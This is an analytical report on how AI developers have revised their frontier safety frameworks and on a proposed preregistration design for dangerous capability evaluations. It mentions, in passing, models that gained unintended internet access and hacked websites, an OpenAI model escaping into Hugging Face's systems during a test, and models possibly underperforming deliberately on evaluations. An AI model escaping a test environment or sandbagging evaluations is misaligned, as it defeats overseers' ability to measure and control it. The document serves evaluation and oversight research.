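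Almost every change was made close to an important decision about a model. This timing is weak evidence of bad faith, because these companies release models so often that nearly any date would be close to such a decision. Staff are also most likely to notice a badly worded threshold while testing a new model. But the timing doesn't rule out bad faith either.

Anthropic keeps a good changelog, which gives the date of each version, the main differences and usually a reason. It does not record which evaluations the company had run when it made the change. Anthropic's rules require it to publish a new version on or before the day it takes effect, with no waiting period, so the company could see a score on Monday and publish a new threshold on Tuesday without breaking its own policy. To find out whether that had happened, a reader would need to compare the changelog with a dated log of evaluation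 runs.

### The February 2026 rewrite

Anthropic's rewrite of its policy was the largest of these changes. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. The most demanding safeguards are now among the industry recommendations, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them on its own.

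It did retain some conditional promises. For example, if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It also promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months.

Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. The company loosened the commitment after learning that its models were getting close to the threshold, but before saying that any of them had crossed it.

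When Anthropic (2026) announced the new version, it said it wanted to restructure the policy before reaching the higher levels. It could have kept the old structure and defined the higher safeguards to be easy to meet, but it thought this would go against the policy's purpose. A critic could reply that a commitment matters most when it is about to become hard to keep, and that this is when Anthropic gave it up. The timing of the change is consistent with both explanations.

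### A threshold that changed twice and was then met

The threshold for AI research shows how much can depend on wording. Under version 3.4 of the policy, Anthropic will consider the threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has accelerated dramatically, probably because AI is doing the research. The policy defines dramatic acceleration as double the normal rate of progress.

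Doubling here means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, which multiplies effective scale by 9. At double the rate, a year would multiply it by 9 × 9, or 81.

The April revision clarified that the doubling applied to progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity, because doubling the input to research need not double the output. The July revision settled whether AI counts as doubling the rate of progress if it only offsets a slowdown. Suppose progress would have slowed to a factor of 3 a year without AI tools, but the tools keep it at 9. AI has then doubled the rate, since two years of progress at the slower rate would give 3 × 3 = 9. Under the July wording this does not count, because progress is no faster than it used to be. Anthropic wants the threshold to catch runaway acceleration,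 and argued that a steady trend gives no strong reason to expect it.

That argument is sensible, but it also rules out one way of meeting the threshold, and the company made it while its models were approaching that threshold. In preregistration terms, the company changed its main outcome and disclosed the change. Someone without access to the results should have judged whether the change was justified.

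Even with the change, Anthropic soon announced that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the announcement came on 10 November 2026, in a filing for Anthropic's stock market listing. Anthropic based it on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, that the model itself did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

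Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the policy counts acceleration that Anthropic expects as well as acceleration it has observed. But this makes the threshold partly a forecast, so testing a single model can't settle whether it has been crossed. The difference could also affect outside review, which version 3.4 requires if a Risk Report has significant redactions and covers a model that crosses this threshold. It is unclear whether the requirement would apply if the threshold were crossed but not by any particular model.

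The policy sets no fixed score even for the first case, in which models replace the research staff. *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi's commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, quotes results from a test of whether models could substitute for the company's researchers. Mythos Preview scored 54.8 percent, Mythos 5 scored 50.3 percent, and an unreleased system called Model 2 scored 62.8 percent. A reader cannot tell from the policy whether 62.8 percent is close to the threshold or far below it. Anthropic writes that it cannot currently say in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold.

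### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The current version of OpenAI's policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), took effect in April 2025 and tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The original 2023 version also tracked persuasion. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the change as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) points out that the change left out mass manipulation.

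OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that other parts of its safety work would deal with it. Zvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, was not convinced. Under the first version of the framework, a model would have reached the critical level if it could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. Zvi agreed that society would have to handle much of the response to such a model, but did not think this excused OpenAI from testing for it.

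OpenAI released o3 the day after publishing the new framework, so it must have finished most of its tests of that model before publishing. Nobody outside the company could rule out that the results influenced the decision, but a dated plan for testing o3 would have made that possible. The timing does not mean that o3 had done alarmingly well at persuasion.

Google DeepMind made the opposite choice about the same risk in September 2025, when it added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. The two leading developers made their decisions within six months of each other and on much the same evidence, so a developer that chooses its own outcomes can find a respectable reason to leave one out.

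The 2025 framework also allows a kind of planned deviation. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections, according to *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025). Announcing this in advance is better than making the change quietly. But the condition depends on a competitor's behaviour, not on how dangerous OpenAI's own model is, so even a perfectly run evaluation would not settle which safeguards the company applies. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review, found the new version clearer than the old one about how tests and safeguards fit together, but still not much of a commitment, because the sections on safeguards did not say how sure OpenAI had to be that the safeguards worked.

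### Astra and the critical threshold

In August 2026 OpenAI had to apply its framework to a model that might have reached the critical level for cybersecurity, the highest level. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a broad goal.

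OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, reports that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Astra meeting the threshold for critical cyber capabilities, given the model's strong evaluation results over the previous few days. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. It announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that Astra did meet the threshold, the first of its models to do so.

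This is the best example so far of a developer following its framework when the result was unwelcome. OpenAI acted because it couldn't rule out that Astra had the capability, without waiting for proof that it did. That puts the burden of proof on showing that the capability is absent, which seems right given the statistics of rule-out results.

Between those two announcements, OpenAI also said that it would rewrite the framework. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published on 18 August, cites the evidence about Astra and the earlier incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company thought the framework, most of which dates from 2023, no longer suited the systems it was building. OpenAI had paused about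 two weeks of training and put its largest run on hold.

OpenAI classified Astra as critical under its old rules two weeks after announcing that it would rewrite them. Announcing new rules during an assessment invites suspicion, but the planned rewrite did not spare Astra. It could still spare later models, and comparing the new framework's cybersecurity threshold with the wording that Astra met would help show whether it does.

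### Were the early thresholds badly drawn?

The developers' main defence is that they wrote their first thresholds before anyone knew how to write good ones, and a fair amount of evidence supports this. In its first policy, Anthropic treated a model's ability to survive and copy itself without human help as a trigger for stricter safeguards. It later decided that models with this ability, at the level first described, would not need those safeguards, and made the ability a trigger for further testing instead. It also found that testing every three months took up time its teams could have spent improving the evaluations.

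Biology is a harder case. Anthropic says its models now pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing those tests does not show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to learn more and considers the results ambiguous, partly because stronger models had appeared by the time the trial ended. Where it could not tell whether a model had crossed the threshold, it applied the safeguards anyway. If developers always did that, a vague threshold would cause false alarms more often than missed dangers.

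Zvi accepts that developers must sometimes relax a rule, since a rule that nobody may ever relax will be weak from the start. But Zvi thinks the bar for relaxing one is too low, especially when a decision is pending. If a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, Zvi expects its developer to change the threshold or find some other way around it. Zvi also expects developers to treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed the threshold even if it technically has not, and thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly made good release decisions so far.

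If that is right, the thresholds constrain developers less than they seem to, and the public depends on the developers' judgement. Zvi's example of a questionable change is Anthropic's May 2026 revision of its biological threshold. A model now meets the threshold if it can replace the few experts able to develop new weapons. Zvi thinks this is a reasonable main scenario but worries about ignoring other routes to the same harm.

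The defence justifies not holding a model tested in 2026 to a threshold written in 2023, but it gives no reason why a developer could not commit to the tests and passing score for one model a few weeks before testing it. Anthropic complained in 2024 that its best tests changed too often for board approval, but that problem supports making approval faster as much as it supports removing it.

Developers can write specific commitments. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building, by 1 January 2027, an internal system that could find ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the outside participants in its bug bounty programme. It said in advance that it would compare the two sets of findings in a report. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the original wording and records that the company met the goal on 6 October. The test was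 whether its own findings were "more substantial in aggregate", which leaves room for judgement. Still, readers can compare the result with a dated commitment, which the policy's capability thresholds do not provide.

Developers can also be cautious when no threshold requires it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, announced that the company had delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, and said that no incident had prompted the delay. The company's policy lets it pause whenever it sees fit. Such a pause is welcome, but the company can also end it whenever it chooses.

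### Late, corrected and disputed reports

Some reports have come out after the model's release. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. Google had called the release experimental and said it would publish the card when the model became generally available. People were already using the model during those weeks, so the experimental label did more to delay the report than to limit public exposure. A plan that requires the report when the public first gets access would prevent this delay.

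Other reports have appeared on time but failed to persuade. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section on automated AI research in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* finds that the report does not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was a survey about how people used the models, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, its question framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had already conceded that its assessments in this area were more subjective than it would like. If Anthropic had named the survey in advance as evidence and specified which answers would count against its conclusion, METR could have made the same criticisms while there was still time to fix the survey.

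Anthropic has since corrected another part of the February report, raising its rating of the risk from its models from very low to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company discovered that the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models had been running without bioweapon filters. The original rating was wrong because Anthropic had left these platforms out of its assessment, not because a capability test was faulty.

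Anthropic deserves some credit for the correction, because few outsiders could have found the error. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) also has separate sections on changes to its research and weapons thresholds since the previous report. These sections are similar to the deviation table that Willroth and Atherton designed for psychologists. Zvi was initially sceptical of these reports but now thinks they reveal a lot that the company did not have to disclose.

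One of those disclosures was that models in one evaluation had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. As Zvi recounts, Anthropic did not notice until the events at OpenAI prompted it to do a large review of past runs. The discovery depended on having both records of the runs and a reason to read them.

OpenAI similarly failed to monitor the model that escaped into Hugging Face's systems because, its chief scientist explained, the company had underestimated what the model could do. It now requires monitoring for its most capable training runs, which uses roughly 20 percent more computing. If a developer decides how closely to monitor a test based on its own estimate of the model's abilities, it will monitor too loosely when that estimate is too low.

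Who does this work at OpenAI is also disputed. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that the company had disbanded its preparedness team the month before. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI denies this and says the team remains. Outsiders have no good way to settle the question, which matters because a framework that assigns tasks to a team is reliable only if that team is adequately staffed.

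### What the law requires

Several governments now require the largest developers to publish a framework, but none of the main laws appears to require them to commit to a test's tasks, elicitation method or passing score before seeing the results.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they define and assess their thresholds for catastrophic risk. When they deploy a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It could therefore see a result, raise a threshold, release the model and explain the change to the public up to 30 days after making it.

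New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). They will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is small for companies of this size.

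Illinois has gone further on checking with SB 315, the first US state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, 2026, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). Voluntary frameworks have mostly lacked an outsider whose job is to compare what a developer promised with what it did, and auditors would fill that role. However, they can only hold a developer to what it wrote down. If a framework says that a model must not "significantly help" a novice but doesn't specify a test or score, an auditor can confirm little more than that the company discussed the question.

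The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to asking for fixed criteria. Signing is voluntary, but it gives developers a recognised way to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories normally define measurable tiers of risk in their frameworks and explain how they will decide whether a risk is acceptable. Each time they update the framework, they must record the date, version number and reason. They also send their frameworks and their reports on individual models to the EU's AI Office, so a regulator holds a dated copy, as the FDA does with drug trials. But the tiers describe levels of capability, so a developer can still wait until late to choose the tasks and scoring rule that place a model in a tier.

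The companies have also begun to separate their legal commitments from their voluntary ones. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices meet the Californian and European requirements. Its Preparedness Framework remains the basis for its decisions and includes practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework and says that its Responsible Scaling Policy is not meant to cover every legal duty. The duty to justify a change applies to the framework that the law requires. It is less clear that it would apply if a company weakened only its voluntary policy, and the changes by Anthropic and OpenAI described above were to their voluntary policies.

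## How to design a preregistration for dangerous capability evaluations

Developers could commit to a test and a passing score for each model before testing it, but they rarely do. Proposals from several groups explain how to write and date such a plan, but give much less guidance on who may change it or what should happen if the model fails. A stronger design would have an outside body approve the plan, hold the test questions and see every result. Most of that design is inferred from what has worked in science, because nobody seems to have compared capability evaluations run this way with ordinary ones.

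### What the existing proposals leave open

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving outside auditors access to developers' confidential information. It recommends that auditors preregister their questions, metrics and criteria for success, but stay free to choose their methods and adjust the scope, because important problems may appear only during the audit. These aims can conflict. An auditor who finds an unexpected weakness should pursue it, but one who depends on the company's fee could use the same freedom to drop a test that might embarrass the company. The passage on preregistration gives no rule for telling these two kinds of change apart.

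*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, offers a step-by-step protocol. Evaluators set their goals, choose their methods and analysis, write a project plan and submit it all to a repository that timestamps it. After collecting and analysing the data, they file a final report that explains any deviations. The protocol accepts any deviation that the evaluators explain clearly. That is reasonable for a company testing a customer service bot, one of the paper's examples, but too lenient for an evaluator who gains from a low score, because almost any late change can be explained plausibly.

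The protocol also doesn't cover how to use the results to decide on deployment. Carro and colleagues wrote it mainly for small and medium-sized teams and acknowledge that it may not cover everything a large lab has to do for a frontier model. They also think it is poorly suited to very short timelines and human uplift studies.

Government bodies have started to endorse preregistration too. The *Best Practice* guide of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, the UK and the EU, says in its glossary that evaluators should review and approve the experiments and a draft of the report before they start setting up the model for testing. Drafting the report early would force them to decide in advance what each possible result means. But the guide covers only automated tests and leaves out uplift studies and the interpretation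 of results. It builds on AI 800-2, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which asked for comments on the draft in January 2026, describes the practices as voluntary.

PRML is a narrower proposal, a file format for recording the criteria for passing a test before the test runs. The file lists the metric, the passing score, a hash of the dataset and a few other settings. The software that implements the format, falsify, computes a hash of the whole file and can obtain an independent timestamp for it. If someone later lowers the passing score from 0.85 to 0.80, the hash no longer matches and the software reports tampering.

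A timestamp proves that the file existed by a certain time, but the software's makers acknowledge that it does not prove that the test came later, that the reported result is true or that the passing score was sensible. Öztürk also points out in *PRML pre-registration integration for Inspect AI eval logs* that the format does not require anyone to publish every claim they register.

Singapore's government runs a testing programme that asks participants to publish the thresholds they use to interpret results, but falsify could work out what separated a good result from a bad one in only three of the 29 published case studies. There is clearly a gap to fill, though demand for the format is less certain. falsify publicly predicted that it would attract at least three outside contributors in 14 days, and it attracted none.

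### A registration for an invented biology test

Suppose a developer is about to train a new model. Its frontier safety framework requires extra safeguards for any model that could significantly help someone with basic laboratory training make a biological weapon. The registration below turns that requirement into a test. The test and its numbers are fictional, but the failures in the last column are real.

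| Field | Entry in the plan | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | A person with basic laboratory training tries to make a known virus and cannot work out why the experiments keep failing. | Coders counting the hypotheses in psychology plans agreed only 14 percent of the time. |
| Tasks | 400 unpublished problems about failed experiments with harmless viruses, with free-text answers. Another 150 are for practice. | Gringras registered a test of sycophancy that actually measured factual knowledge. |
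| Model version | The version that the developer intends to release, in a copy that does not refuse requests. Any further training requires a new test. | Gringras had to discard 2,000 responses from the wrong model. |
| Minimum elicitation | Web search, laboratory manuals, training on the practice problems and at least 200 hours of expert work. | GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5 percent of a class of software flaws in one set-up and 71 percent in a better one. |
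| Attempts | Five answers per problem. One correct answer is enough to solve it. | Of the psychology plans written without a structured form, 57 percent left open when to stop collecting data. |
| Scoring | A named AI model marks the answers using a fixed guide. Two biologists also mark 80 of the problems. | A keyword search would have created, reversed or overstated four of Gringras's five exploratory findings. |
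| Exclusions | Reviewers who cannot see the scores may replace a faulty problem. A refusal or a repeated crash counts as a solved problem. | In 17 of 27 psychology studies, researchers departed from their exclusion rules, and only five of those studies fully disclosed it. |
| Decision rule | The model passes if it solves 64 problems or fewer. | About a third of medical studies had a discrepancy between registered and published primary outcomes. |
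| Action | Release, a retest or a delay, depending on the score. | The FDA can fine sponsors that do not post trial results but had never done so. |

The choice of tasks matters most, because careful work on the other fields cannot make up for a bad choice here. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that regulators require developers to publish and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations. Outside experts would review the justifications, and development would stop if the justifications were inadequate. One of those assumptions is that a model that fails the substitute tasks could not do the dangerous one. Here, that holds only if the attacker needs help with failed experiments. A model that could suggest a procedure that seldom fails could be dangerous and still score low. The developer should explain in the plan why it has ruled this out, and reviewers with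 laboratory experience should try to refute that explanation.

The test also needs a control. Before the new model exists, experienced virologists attempt 100 of the practice problems. If they solve fewer than half, the problems are probably faulty or too hard, and the developer has to revise them. Without this control, the developer could register a test that would never show a model to be dangerous, much as Fafuła registered a confidence cutoff that almost no answer could reach.

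Reuel and colleagues suggest recording the expected score before the run, which would help catch suspiciously low results. Suppose the previous model solved 10 percent of the problems and the developer expects the new one to solve between 12 and 18 percent. A score of 3 percent should lead to an investigation before anyone clears the model. The model might be underperforming deliberately, or its score might have been lowered by a fault in the software that runs it, a problem the International Network lists as common.

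Evaluators must spend at least 200 hours on elicitation and continue until another 50 hours adds fewer than five solved practice problems, so they cannot use up the time on half-hearted attempts. They test their methods on the practice problems and keep the 400 final ones for the official run. The International Network considers mixing the two sets one of the most common and serious mistakes in elicitation. Its rule of thumb is to reserve 20 to 30 percent of the tasks for the final test. This plan reserves 73 percent because evaluators need many tasks to rule out a capability with confidence.

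The developer also has to promise in the plan to give evaluators enough access to train the model on the practice problems. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators can often only send a model questions and read its answers, which would not let them train it.

The plan allows five answers per problem, assuming the attacker could try about five suggestions before running out of materials. A different threat would justify a different number. A hacker, for example, can often retry an attack thousands of times with little effort.

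The plan should follow Vaccaro's template for scoring and give the AI marker's exact version, its full instructions and a procedure for disagreements. In this example, the biologists mark all 400 problems if they disagree with the AI marker on more than eight of their 80. The plan should also specify whether the score describes only these problems or all problems of this kind. The developer needs the broader claim, which carries more uncertainty. NIST found that a statistical method called a generalised linear mixed model can often measure that kind of uncertainty more precisely than current techniques, using results from 22 frontier models on three benchmarks. The example uses a simpler calculation that treats the problems as independent, so no two problems should come from the same experiment.

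Counting refusals and crashes as solved problems gives the developer a reason to prevent them, even if it may seem harsh. If they counted as unsolved, each one would lower the model's score and help clear it.

### What each score triggers

The fictional threshold is a 20 percent success rate, or 80 of the 400 problems. The plan sets out three possible results:

| Problems solved | Conclusion | What the developer must do |
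|---|---|---|
| 0–64 | The model is below the threshold. | It may release the model without extra biology safeguards. |
| 65–93 | The test has not ruled out the capability. | It must add the safeguards before release, unless the model passes one retest on 400 new problems. |
| 94 or more | The model is above the threshold. | It must delay release until outside reviewers approve the safeguards. No retest. |

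A model exactly at the threshold would score 64 or lower, and so pass, about 2.4 percent of the time. The retest raises its chance of passing by luck to 4.7 percent. Without the retest, the passing score could be 66 and that chance would still be below 5 percent.

With this caution, a model could fail by chance, and the developer would have to add safeguards it did not need. A model with a true success rate of 15 percent would pass the first test about 74 percent of the time, and 93 percent of the time with the retest. The developer could reduce the risk of such a failure by paying for a longer test.

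The evaluator should not set the passing score. *Rationalizing Pre-Analysis Plans* (Kasy and Spiess, 2022) models preregistration in this order: a decision-maker first commits to a rule, then an analyst chooses a plan, sees the data and reports results. An AI company is usually both decision-maker and analyst. Ideally a regulator would set the rule, but having the company's board set it would still separate the decision from the people running the test.

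The recommendation to link scores to actions is an inference from registered reports, which suggest that people behave differently when they know the consequences of a result in advance. But an AI developer's promise to delay a product would be much harder to honour than a journal's promise to publish.

### Lodging the plan before the model exists

The developer should register the plan before it starts training the model, so that it cannot first try several tests on the model and register the one with the lowest score. Thomas and colleagues showed that researchers can register a study for models that do not yet exist, although chance probably explains much of what they found. The argument for registering early therefore rests mostly on logic. Early registration also offers limited protection, since a developer can learn a lot about the next model by testing the current one.

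Even honest teams can carry out the steps of a preregistered study in the wrong order. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026), a preregistered study of outdated information in AI models, used Bitcoin's public ledger to timestamp its plans. For three steps, the timestamp came 5 to 22 minutes after the first results, so readers have to trust the team's own logs about which came first. In *What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn* (2026), researchers planned to train 60 small models before evaluating any of them. But their software evaluated each model as soon as it was ready, so they saw results before they corrected an error in a file and reached a verdict. Both teams disclosed these problems. A company with a product to launch might not disclose them, so an outside body should control when the official test can begin.

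That body should also keep the run log. It could hold the 400 final problems and send them to the model from its own server, which would record the date, model version and settings of every run. The developer could not secretly run the official test because it would not have the problems. The International Network also recommends labelling each run as debugging, development or final, which would make it harder to dismiss an unwelcome result as a trial run.

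The developer could still write similar problems and test the model on them as often as it liked. Those results might help it decide when to submit the model, but it could not use a private score in place of the official one.

The evidence for a run log is indirect. Nobody knows how many capability evaluations go unreported, but most of the older antidepressant trials that the FDA judged negative never appeared in a journal.

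### Who approves the plan and checks the report

The outside body, such as a government AI safety institute, should review the plan as referees do in Stage 1 of a registered report. This part of the design has the best evidence, because registered reports have a good record. However, nobody has separated the benefit of review from the benefit of the promise to publish.

Carro and colleagues point out that letting reviewers demand changes also makes it risky for a developer to submit a plan for a test it has secretly finished. Even a small change could mean that the finished test no longer matches the approved plan.

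The same body should receive all the results, as the FDA does with drug trials, and have the power to delay a release. The developer should also commit to reporting the result whatever it is, even if the model is cancelled. The body could publish a list of registered tests with a due date for each report, so anyone could see which reports were missing. Newer antidepressant trials were far more likely to appear in a journal if they had a public registry number, though the trials with numbers may also have been more recent.

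Comparing the report with the plan should then be a paid part of someone's job. Otherwise it may rarely happen, as is the case at many medical journals. RegCheck could speed up the comparison, but a person should check its findings. Brundage and colleagues propose letting the company correct factual errors in a draft audit report and keeping its objections on record, so that readers can see how the auditor answered them.

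An auditor who relies on a developer for income has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues want standard contracts to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and they call for research into other ways to pay for audits. For example, developers could pay into a common fund that assigns an auditor to each test. Such a fund is untested for AI, although FDA statisticians already check drug companies' analyses without working for the companies.

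### Which changes need outside approval

No plan will anticipate everything, so evaluators need a way to change it. Psychologists mostly ask whether a researcher disclosed a change. Disclosure matters in dangerous capability evaluations too, but changes that could lower the score deserve more scrutiny than changes that could raise it.

Evaluators should be free to add new prompts, tools or training at any time, provided they also complete the registered test and the higher score counts. They would then have no reason to hold back a better method they discovered halfway through. An addition that evaluators expect to raise the score may lower it instead. Gringras found, for example, that splitting questions into parts lowered scores on several tests. Because the higher score counts, such an addition cannot help clear the model.

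Any change that could lower the score needs approval from the outside body, and the people who decide should not know the results so far. These changes include removing problems, allowing fewer answers, adopting a stricter marking guide and raising the threshold. A change that could move the score either way, such as replacing the AI marker, also needs approval. Hong and colleagues came close to this standard when they amended their laboratory trial with their ethics board's approval while they were still blinded.

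This rule would reconcile the two aims of Brundage and colleagues. Auditors could add questions and look for new dangers without permission, but they could not drop a registered test on their own.

Counting the highest score increases false alarms. If evaluators ran five full tests on fresh problems, a model with a true success rate of 15 percent would pass all five only about 22 percent of the time. Evaluators should therefore try new methods on the practice problems and use the final problems only for a method that clearly helps. They should also keep to five answers per problem, the number set in the plan to match what the attacker could afford. A developer that thinks a high score was a fluke could ask the outside body for a new set of problems.

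The asymmetric rule is the most speculative part of the design. It follows from the developer's incentive and the statistics of repeated tests, but there is no record of how it works in practice. Evaluators might disagree about which way a change would move the score, and a developer might overwhelm the outside body with requests. The rule should also be reversed for tests where a high score benefits the developer, such as a test of how well its safeguards block harmful requests.

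### Keeping dangerous details secret

Publishing the plan for a biology test could help an attacker, and it could teach later models to recognise the questions. The developer can instead publish a hash of the plan and keep the plan secret. If the developer later shows the plan to an auditor, the auditor can recompute the hash to confirm that the plan has not changed. falsify has an option that publishes only the hash and its timestamps.

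With a hash alone, a developer could still cheat by writing ten plans with different passing scores, publishing all ten hashes and later revealing only a plan under which the model passed. The outside body should therefore hold the full plan and accept only one per test. An outsider could also guess a short plan by computing the hash for every likely passing score until one matched. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random number to the file before hashing it.

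The public would still have to trust the body that holds the plan. The developer could limit how much trust is needed by publishing a general description of the threat, the number of problems, the passing score and the action that each result triggers. None of these would help anyone make a weapon. Only the problems, the marking guide and some of the elicitation methods need to stay secret.

### Time, changing methods and open-ended testing

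Developers may object that they cannot delay a release for all this. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators already have very little time, usually days rather than weeks, and that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Much of the extra work can happen while the model is still training. Carro and colleagues argue that preregistration in general brings forward work that evaluators would otherwise have to do later. A developer could also reuse most of a plan for the next model. PCI Registered Reports, which organises reviews of registered reports, has a format for long research programmes and a system of scheduled review. A safety institute could similarly book reviewers for the date it expects a plan.

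Testing would still cause some delay. Two hundred hours of elicitation on the finished model would take five experts about a week, and a laboratory trial can take months. If the release date cannot move, the developer can release the model with the extra safeguards and remove them if the model later passes. Anthropic has already applied safeguards when it could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold.

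One reason Anthropic gave for no longer fixing its tests in advance is that methods change quickly. This is a better argument against a permanent test than against preregistration, because a preregistered plan for one model only has to last until that model's test is over. The developer can adopt better tasks for the next model, and under the asymmetric rule it can use better elicitation immediately.

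Registration should not replace red-teaming, in which testers look for dangers without a fixed script. Brundage and colleagues consider this essential for finding weaknesses that structured tests miss. Red-teamers should be able to stop a release by finding a serious danger, but a developer should not be able to clear a model just because red-teamers found none, since without a plan nobody can tell how hard they looked.

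### Training a model to pass

A developer could train its model to do badly on a known test while leaving the dangerous ability intact. This could also happen by accident if the test problems ended up in the training data along with instructions to refuse them. The usual defence is to sequester the test data, which means keeping it from developers.

NIST began a programme of this kind in 2026. Its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* describes voluntary tests on data that developers have not seen, with public results. Data owners contribute unpublished datasets, each with a task, and developers submit their models, according to Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*. The first tests use images from quantum science, genomics and public safety, so they provide no evidence about dangerous capabilities. Developers also want high scores on these tests. The programme does show that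 a government body can hold test data and run models on it, although NIST warns that results on its small set of tasks may not apply to new ones.

A developer may refuse to hand over its most advanced model, because a thief could steal it from the testing body. The body could instead send the problems to the developer's servers, but the developer could then record them. Brundage and colleagues propose that companies promise not to view, keep or train on test material without the auditor's consent. They also suggest adding marked data to the test, which can later help reveal whether a model was trained on the test material. Neither measure is foolproof, so the safest course is to retire each set of problems after one use. Writing 400 new biology problems for every model would be expensive, though probably cheap compared with training the model.

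### Box-ticking

Brundage and colleagues worry that rigid standards would turn audits into a box-ticking exercise and that loose ones would let companies shop for a lenient auditor. The first danger is worth taking seriously, because many plans in psychology stayed vague even when researchers used a structured form. An AI developer could likewise fill in all nine fields of the example and still register a useless test.

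Stage 1 reviewers can send back a vague plan, but they may become less strict as the work becomes routine. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the US board that inspects the auditors of public companies. It could withdraw the credentials of firms that do poor work and have a second auditor repeat some audits with the same access. In capability evaluations, a second team could try to raise the score of a model that had already passed. If it often succeeded, the original elicitation was too weak, even if the first team had followed its plan carefully.
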